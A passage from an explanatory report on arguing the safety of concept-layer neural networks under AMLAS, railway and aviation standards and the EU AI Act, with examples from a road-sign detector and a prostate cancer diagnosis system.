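Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability, alongside reusability, as one of several practical considerations at the learning stage. Developers must show that choices made for such reasons do not compromise the safety requirements. A developer who chose a CBM because it is easier to inspect would therefore have to justify its extra errors. AMLAS does not prevent developers from using concept tests as evidence, but they get no automatic credit for an interpretable design.

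The verification stage suits the more demanding concept tests. Verifiers must work independently of the model's developers and look for realistic cases likely to cause trouble. These cases could include signs with a hidden symbol or an unfamiliar combination of features. Paterson and colleagues also describe increasing simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its target. Running the same test on each concept could show whether the symbol becomes unreadable in lighter fog than the shape does.

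AMLAS also accepts formal proofs, but developers must justify that the proven property captures the intent of the safety requirement. For example, a proof about the label predictor's outputs for all 43 concept codes would not cover the concept predictor.

A model that passes these tests can still change when developers install it in a car. In the example, the car's computer stores the model's weights with less precision, so the developers have to repeat the verification tests there. With hard concepts, a small change could turn a score of 0.51 into 0.49 and switch a concept off. The repeated tests should therefore check the concepts as well as the final class.

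### Rail is still settling its argument

Driverless trains on open lines need to detect people and obstacles on the track, but the railway industry has not agreed on how to argue that a learned detector is safe. Thomas and Conrad note that EN 50716, the European railway software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Developers are borrowing ideas from road vehicles and aviation.

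Even the required level of performance is uncertain, and concept scores cannot determine what it should be. One approach compares the system with a human driver, who might be assumed to make one error in a thousand hours. But a study of railway accidents found that drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A target based on real drivers might therefore be much less demanding than the assumed error rate implies. The German research project safe.trAIn uses a target of a 1 per cent chance of failure when the function is needed. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 independent trials without a failure.

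Concept layers might help with traceability, which means linking each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. Engineers can do this with ordinary code, but the behaviour of a neural network is spread across a huge number of weights. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into small groups, writing requirements and tests for each group, and using explanation methods to find the parts of the network that help meet those requirements. They expect this to solve the problem at least partly.

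A concept output named "person" would be a convenient place to attach such a requirement to support the specification and intended-features claims, provided the output responds to people and the later decision uses it.

Thomas and Conrad expect the measures for a single learned component to achieve only a low level of safety integrity, which is too low for most safety-critical uses. They recommend adding conventional checks, different models running in parallel, or comparisons with maps and positioning data. A concept layer in the same network is a weak substitute because one bad image can cause errors in both the concepts and the predicted class. For the construction zone assistant, an up-to-date map of roadworks would be a more independent check for a missed sign.

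### Explanations for developers and for users

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance separates explanations for developers and investigators from those for the people who operate a system. Tests for leakage or missing concepts belong to the first kind and could support the intended-features claim. A live display of concept scores belongs to the second kind and would support the oversight claim only if tests with users show that it helps them. Neither would replace evidence of how well the system performs in flight.

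Thomas and Conrad also describe an aviation framework based on three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the specification must describe the behaviour people want, the product must follow the specification, and anything extra in the product must do no unacceptable harm. A concept list could support the argument about intent. Concept leakage would be a problem under innocuity, because the outputs carry information that the specification does not mention.

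The EU's AI Act sets similar duties in three articles for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Readable concepts could help developers meet Articles 13 and 14, but developers would still need tests with users, as the study of optometrists showed. Readable concepts cannot make an inaccurate model meet Article 15.

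### Evidence from products in use

The concept-layer studies discussed so far describe benchmarks, prototypes and trials. None describes an approval in which a regulator relied on concept evidence, so they cannot show how much weight a regulator would give it or whether it would reduce the testing required.

Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis and is in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, people working on the system identified a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The AI could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This led them to reassess the hazard analysis.

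A clinician can read the map as evidence, but that does not make it a concept layer, because a system can produce a map without basing its diagnosis on it. Whether or not the diagnosis depends on the map, a clinician who relies on the map could underestimate the extent of the cancer. A test that checked only the diagnosis would count such a case as a success if the diagnosis was correct.
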